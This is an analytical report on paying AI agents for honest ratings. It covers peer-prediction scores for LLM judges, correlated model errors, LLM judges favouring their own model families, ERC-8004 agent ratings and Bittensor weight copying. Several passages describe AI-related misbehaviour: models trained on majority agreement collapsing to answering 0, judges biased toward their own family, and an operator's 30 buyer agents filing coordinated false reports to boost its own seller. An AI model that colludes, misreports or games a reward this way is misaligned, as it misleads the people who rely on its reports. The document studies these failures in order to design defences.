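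The method could be useful for ratings because it needs no second witness. A buyer's agent with the delivery record could answer 64 times and use its own answers as the group. If the seller writes that he is sure the lens arrived in perfect condition, this training might keep the agent from repeating the claim. However, the experiment used general-knowledge questions, and a seller who can offer a refund puts a different kind of pressure on the agent than a user who states an opinion.

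### Three judges that end up agreeing

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a peer score without retraining any model. One model answers exam questions, and three others with about 7 billion parameters each judge whether the answers are right. The center uses the determinant mechanism to score the judges against each other in batches of eight questions. Over ten rounds, it shifts each judge's probability of saying "correct" in the direction that raises that judge's score. The judges' majority verdict then determines the answer.

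The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

| Judge | ARC-Challenge before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9% | 85.0% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.2% | 86.2% | 42.4% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 59.8% | 86.0% | 46.2% | 68.7% |
| Majority vote | 70.7% | 87.0% | 50.8% | 70.7% |

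These are large gains, though they don't extend to every test. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

It is doubtful that the judges became more honest.

 

Chen and colleagues define an honest judge as one that reports its own judgement. The second judge in the table started with 57% accuracy on ARC-Challenge and ended with 86%, so it must have changed its answers to at least 29% of the questions. All three judges finished within about one percentage point of each other. The most likely explanation is that repeated scoring on the same questions passed information between the judges, and the weaker two moved toward the strongest. That is an improvement on an exam, but a buyer who changes her report of a scratched lens to match other people's reports removes information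 from the record.

The proof also assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that the judges run separately. But models that run separately can still make the same mistakes if they learned them from the same training, and two of these three judges are built on Qwen models.

### Paying for a shared mistake

If two models both get a four-option question wrong and choose among the wrong options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. Real models pick the same one much more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

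Closely related models tend to share the most errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing raters from different developers doesn't fully solve this. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to have more errors in common, so using better models won't necessarily help. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but with only 12 such questions, the overlap could be due to chance.

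For example, suppose half of all deliveries are good. One rater agent judges 90% of deliveries correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the other raters' mistakes. Two copies of another model each judge only 80% correctly and always make the same mistakes. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the copies earn 0.5 from each other, because they always agree about the same delivery and agree half the time about different ones. The better rater agrees with each copy about the same delivery 74% of the time, so it earns 0.24 from each. Averaged over both peers, each copy earns 0.37, more than the better rater's 0.24.

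A filter based on this score would remove the best rater first, and training that rater on the score would teach it the copies' mistakes. More independent raters would help, but they would outscore the two copies only if there were at least five of them, each 90% accurate.

Several research groups have trained models on agreement alone, rewarding each answer that matches the majority of the model's own answers. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way for 846 steps was answering 0 to problems whose correct answers it had already worked out in its reasoning. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that performance dropped sharply under this majority-vote reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward makes the model ever more certain of the answer it already thought most likely, whether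 or not that answer is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked agreement during training and found that it rose much faster under this reward than when the model learned from correct answers.

Peer-prediction scores give no reward for answering 0 every time, which is an advantage over rewarding plain agreement. They give less protection against a model that becomes certain of a different wrong answer on each question, since those answers vary just as honest ones do. However, wrong votes don't always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority voting can replace checking the answers, and examines whether the errors across a batch of questions have a common component. It describes when such training works as an unsettled question.

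### Favouring their own kind

Models that rate other models' work may also favour some of them. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias after accounting for answer quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher marks than the quality justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

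The size of the bias depends heavily on the model. On Arena Hard, a set of user requests, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. Showing judges the models' real names reduced the bias in large models and increased it in small ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that labels can bias a judge in either direction.

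Forbidding agents to rate themselves doesn't stop them from favouring other agents in the same model family, and peer payments can make this bias worse. If two raters from the same family both favour sellers' agents from that family, their reports will match for a reason unrelated to how the sellers behaved, much as when human raters copied the photographs in a listing. The center can sort the sellers' agents by family only if it knows which model runs each agent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats family preference as an error that a center can correct without a trusted score for every answer. All these measurements concern the quality of written answers, and a model may be more or less partial when it reports a late delivery.

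### From exam questions to conduct

Every model in these experiments saw the question it had to answer, whereas a buyer's agent reports on a delivery that the other agents never saw. In slides for a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that if a participant knows something and is aware that nobody else does, the score gives that participant no reason to report it. They suggest using a large and varied group, possibly including people, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one who knows. They describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. A larger, more varied group may help with scratched lenses, since other buyers may have received them too, but not with a broken promise that only one buyer heard.

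A model trained on the score may also learn to say what its peers say. The slides include a puzzle in which a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and the question is how many times it turns. The obvious answer is 3, but the right one is 4. (The setter of the same problem in the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam, got it wrong.)

Suppose the right answer to a question is 4, but nine models in ten answer 3, each independently of the others. Suppose also that the expert gives a peer's "3" a probability of 0.7 before it reads the source's answer, 0.9 after reading "3" and 0.4 after reading "4". A source that has worked out the right answer would then score 0.12 on average for writing "3" and −0.43 for writing "4", so training pushes it toward the mistake. If the expert's predictions reflected how common the mistake was, the score would neither penalise nor reward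 the right answer, because the source's answer would no longer help to predict anyone else's. A buyer's agent has the same problem if most other agents call late parcels "fine".

Simulated games would allow a closer test, because researchers log what each agent did. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini announce whether and whom they will attack, then act. In one version, each agent sees how often its neighbours' past announcements matched their actions. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents decide after each interaction whether they are satisfied with it and whether to gossip about it. Agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) write evaluations of each other in their own words.

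Researchers could combine these designs in a game where agents trade and each reports only on its own trades. They could train the agents on a peer score and compare the reports with the game's log. The game would need some sellers who treat different buyers differently and some who break private promises, since exam questions have no equivalent of either.

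## Ratings between AI agents in open networks

When one company's purchasing agent deals with another company's sales agent, neither may have any information about the other. Some public networks collect ratings for this situation. The best documented is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. ASPERN, an analytics firm, counts 941,317 registrations under the standard as of October 2026. It also counts 412,718 jobs that agents have done for each other on Base, one of the compatible blockchains.

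### Who may rate an agent

The rules for posting a rating have become looser over time. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) let a buyer's agent leave feedback only if the seller's agent had authorised it when accepting the job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, turned this into a signed permission but acknowledged that fake accounts could still inflate a reputation, because a seller can authorise buyers it owns.

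The version that went live in January 2026 requires no such permission. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, anyone with a wallet can rate an agent, except its owner and approved operators. Each rating records the sender's address, a number and up to two tags for what the number measures. It can also link to a file with proof of payment. A rater can withdraw a rating but can't erase it.

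The standard leaves it to others to decide which raters to believe and how to combine their ratings. It doesn't pay anyone for an honest report. The first draft mentions incentives for feedback only as a possible future direction.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined about 155,000 ratings posted on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

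| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged raters whose wallets were first funded from the same source. This method could also flag unrelated raters who bought their first coins on the same exchange, so the percentages may be too high. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and tags to one agent after another, which suggests automation. Some flagged ratings lowered scores. On BNB Smart Chain, agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings would typically score about 9 points higher without the flagged ones.

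The numbers also lack a common scale. Some are grades out of 5 or 100, while others are yes-or-no answers or revenue in dollars. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. The registry averages ratings only from raters the reader names, so this attack fails if the reader leaves out the attacker. But a buyer's agent that knows nothing about the seller probably doesn't know the seller's raters either.

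Several services try to solve this by filtering ratings. Quicknode's explorer gives less weight to wallets with little history. Trust Agent, a scoring service, gives a single vote to all wallets first funded from the same source. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets out a format for feedback from an approved list of raters and caps or ignores feedback in other formats. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where agents submit ratings with evidence and older ratings count for less. All four adjust how much a report counts after it arrives, and none describes a payment that would make honesty the rater's best response.

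Most of these raters may not be agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that feedback comes mainly from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rate each other.

### How Bittensor pays for agreement

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays its raters. Computers called miners provide services such as running AI models, and other participants called validators score their work. Each validator has a stake, which is the amount of the network's currency that it has locked up or that others have entrusted to it. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) puts the rewards at millions of dollars a month.

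A validator divides a total weight of 1 among the miners it has scored. The network then applies a rule called Yuma Consensus. For each miner, it finds the highest weight that validators with a majority of the stake support, which Bittensor typically sets at 51%, and cuts every higher weight down to that level. Suppose four validators score one miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Weight given | Weight counted |
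|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| B | 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 10% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Only A and D, which together hold 50% of the stake, support a weight of 0.30 or more. Adding B brings the support for 0.25 to 80%, so 0.25 becomes the consensus. D might be trying to enrich a miner it owns, which the rule would prevent.

Each validator is paid a share of the reward attached to a miner, in proportion to its stake multiplied by its counted weight, and the network smooths these shares over time. D has wasted 0.35 of its weight, which it could have given to other miners. C gets a smaller share of this miner's reward because it scored the miner below the consensus. Opentensor shows that, if the miners' rewards are fixed, a validator earns the most in a single round by submitting the consensus.

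This is close to paying raters for matching each other, and it has the same weakness. If all validators submit identical weights, the rule cuts nothing and each earns in proportion to its stake, whether or not anyone has tested a miner. Bittensor says that the rule keeps the network honest when validators with most of the stake are honest, but the formula gives those validators no reason to be honest. Validators do have another reason to rate honestly, since their stake would lose value if the network stopped finding good miners, but a validator with a small stake would bear little of that loss.

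### Copying, and the delay against it

The blockchain publishes every validator's weights, so validators don't have to guess what the others will say. A validator can copy the latest consensus and skip the testing, which Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes as free-riding. The copier may earn more per unit of stake than an honest validator, whose measurements will sometimes differ from the consensus. Copying also helps new validators attract stake, because it produces at once the good returns that Taostats' *Weight Copying* says they need before others will entrust them with it.

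Bittensor responds by hiding the weights until they are out of date. In the version that Opentensor describes, a validator first publishes a code calculated from its weights and a random number, and reveals both later. The code commits the validator to its weights without disclosing them. Without the random number, the same weights would always produce the same code, and a copier could learn to recognise it. A newer version, which Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates to December 2024, keeps the weights encrypted for a set period.

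Opentensor tested the delay by adding an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake to past data from 30 subnets, the separate markets within Bittensor. On 20 of them, a delay of 1.2 to 22.8 hours was enough to push the copier's earnings per unit of stake below the median validator's. On the other 10, no delay up to 22.8 hours was enough.

Copying remained worthwhile even on the first 20 subnets. A validator that stopped copying would have to entrust its stake to another validator, which by default keeps 18% of the return. Copying is therefore more profitable as long as it earns more than 82% of what the median validator earns, and it did on all 30 subnets. Longer delays also make it harder for good new miners to get noticed before the network removes them.

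Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* warns that the method works only if the consensus changes enough during the delay. If the best miners this week were also the best last week, old weights are nearly as good as new ones. A marketplace with stable sellers would have the same problem.

No one seems to have independently measured what happened after the rollout. In August 2025, TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quoted a staking company's claim that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators had become negligible. The company has an interest in saying so. Even if the claim is true, copiers are still better off than honest validators, because they earn about the same without doing the work.

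Opentensor proposes peer prediction for services whose quality nobody can verify, such as generating images. It describes the multi-task rule of Shnayder and colleagues, under which raters who gave everything the same score would earn nothing. But Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, updated in August 2026, still describes the consensus rule as the basis for validators' pay.

### A market with a hundred buyers

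Suppose 100 buyer agents each deal with six sellers chosen at random from 20 seller agents. After each deal, the buyer reports whether the seller's statements proved "accurate" or "inaccurate", which produces 600 reports, or about 30 per seller. As in the running example, half of the sellers are careful and half are careless. Statements prove accurate 85% of the time for careful sellers and 45% of the time for careless ones.

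Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule suits this market because it needs neither a prior nor forecasts. The center runs it as follows:

1. Buyers submit sealed reports, as on Bittensor, and the center opens them all together.
2. For each report, the center picks a reference rater at random from the other buyers who dealt with that seller.
3. It adds 1 point if these reports match, then subtracts 1 if the two buyers' reports on two different sellers match.

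Two buyers therefore need only one seller in common, as long as each has also dealt with another seller. If each buyer has dealt with six sellers, about 92% of pairs qualify. Kong's determinant mechanism would need four shared sellers, and only about 4% of pairs have that many.

An honest buyer again averages 0.08 points per report, so if checking a seller's statements takes 2 cents' worth of computing, the center must pay 25 cents a point to cover it. The 600 reports cost the center $12 if buyers put down deposits that cover negative scores. Without deposits, it must add 25 cents to every payment so that nobody owes money, which raises the total to $162. That is a lot for a market like the one on Base, where Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent with traceable income had received a total of 70 cents.

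### Thirty buyers with one owner

Now suppose that one person or company, the operator, runs 30 of the 100 buyers and also owns a seller. The operator picks its own seller and nine of the other 19 without regard to their conduct, and has all 30 buyers call those ten accurate and the other ten inaccurate.

Like the raters who copied the photographs, these agents score about 0.5 against each other, and they average 0 against an honest buyer. The reference rater belongs to the same operator with probability 29/99, so each of the 30 agents averages about 0.15 points, nearly twice what it would earn if everyone were honest. The honest buyers' average drops to 0.056 because the center sometimes scores them against the operator's agents. In this example, 17 agents are enough for the operator to gain from the scheme.

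The operator's reports can also give a careless seller a better record than a careful one. Each seller has about 21 honest reports and nine from the operator. A careful seller that the operator condemns ends up with 59.5% "accurate" reports, while a careless seller that it praises gets 61.5%.

If the center knows who owns the agents, it can fix most of this:

- It never scores two agents of the same operator against each other. The false reports then average 0, and honesty pays the operator 0.08 a report again.
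- It picks an operator first and then one of that operator's agents as the reference rater. An honest buyer's chance of meeting one of the 30 falls from about 30% to 5%.
- It counts all of an operator's reports on a seller as one. The condemned careful seller is back at 81% and the praised careless one at about 48%.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar limit for ERC-8004, along with a ban on rating an agent from any wallet that shares a source of funds with the agent's owner. But an honest operator with 30 agents has seen far more deals than a single buyer, and counting it only once discards most of that information.

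It is harder to find out who owns which wallets. Trust Agent acknowledges that one owner's wallets look independent if they are funded from many sources. Proof of identity would be stronger evidence. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, a company announcement from October 2026, describes a protocol that lets a website ask an agent to prove which verified person it acts for. But a group of real people can lend their names to one operator, much as paid reviewers on Amazon lend their accounts. *AgentValve* (2026) instead describes a system for authorising payments that limits the total that honest agents will extend to a suspect group, and adding fake members to the group can't raise that limit.

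### What the operator gains from honesty

The payment for a report goes to the operator, and the model that wrote the report may never learn of it. The payment can affect the report only through what the operator does, such as choosing a model or writing its instructions. This has advantages. An operator can study the payment rule and simulate it before deciding, which few human raters would do. It also has a reason to replace a model that sellers can easily talk round, since that model's reports will match those of independent buyers less often. (If everyone uses the same model, the same sales talk may work on all of them, and the reports will match anyway.)

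However, the proofs in earlier sections consider whether one rater can gain by lying while everyone else is honest. The operator of 30 agents can change all their instructions at the same moment, and cares about their combined gain.

An operator with its own seller also has a stake in the reports. Suppose the center has fixed the reference raters and pays 25 cents a point. Calling a rival inaccurate after an honest deal costs the operator about 3 cents on average, and covering up a false statement costs just under 6 cents. If either lie brings its seller one extra sale worth more than the lie costs, the operator profits by lying. The center could raise the payments, but they would soon exceed what many of these deals are worth.

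### Checking the transcript instead

Agents negotiate in text, so they can keep a complete record of what they said. If the seller's agent signs each message with its private key, it can't later deny sending it. The center can then confirm from the signed messages, without a second buyer's report, that the seller privately promised Ana a free repair.

A signature shows only that the seller made a statement. Whether the statement was true takes further evidence, and some statements are much easier to check than others:

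| Seller's statement | Evidence | What remains for peer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "The price is $40 with no extra fees" | Payment record | Nothing |
| "It will ship today" | Carrier's log | Little, if the carrier is independent |
| "The program passes your tests" | Running it again | Nothing, if the tests are fixed |
| "The lens has no scratches" | Photographs, which either side can fake | Most of it |

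For computing jobs, the check can be automatic. A contributor to the forum thread on *ERC-8004* suggests holding the buyer's money until a third party that both sides trust has rerun the job. Another developer in the thread describes a contract that settles disputes over computing work and writes the result to both the validation and the reputation registry. But Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the three blockchains they studied.

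The center needs to check only some of the reports. Opentensor suggests inserting occasional tests with known answers, with penalties that grow as the tests become rarer. If a lie is worth $1 and the center checks 5% of reports, the penalty must exceed $20. The center has to collect this as a deposit in advance, because an agent could otherwise abandon its identity and start again with a new one. Owning 30 agents doesn't help, since each false report carries the same risk whatever the other 29 agents report.

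A buyer can leave out of a transcript the message in which the seller corrected a mistake. Each signed message can include a code calculated from the previous message, so that a gap is visible. Companies may also refuse to hand over transcripts that reveal the highest price they would pay.

An operator that owns both the buyer and the seller can produce a transcript with valid signatures and a genuine payment between its own wallets, losing only the transaction fees. Requiring proof of payment, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, would therefore make fake ratings more expensive without preventing them. The center would still have to find out whether the buyer and the seller were independent of each other.
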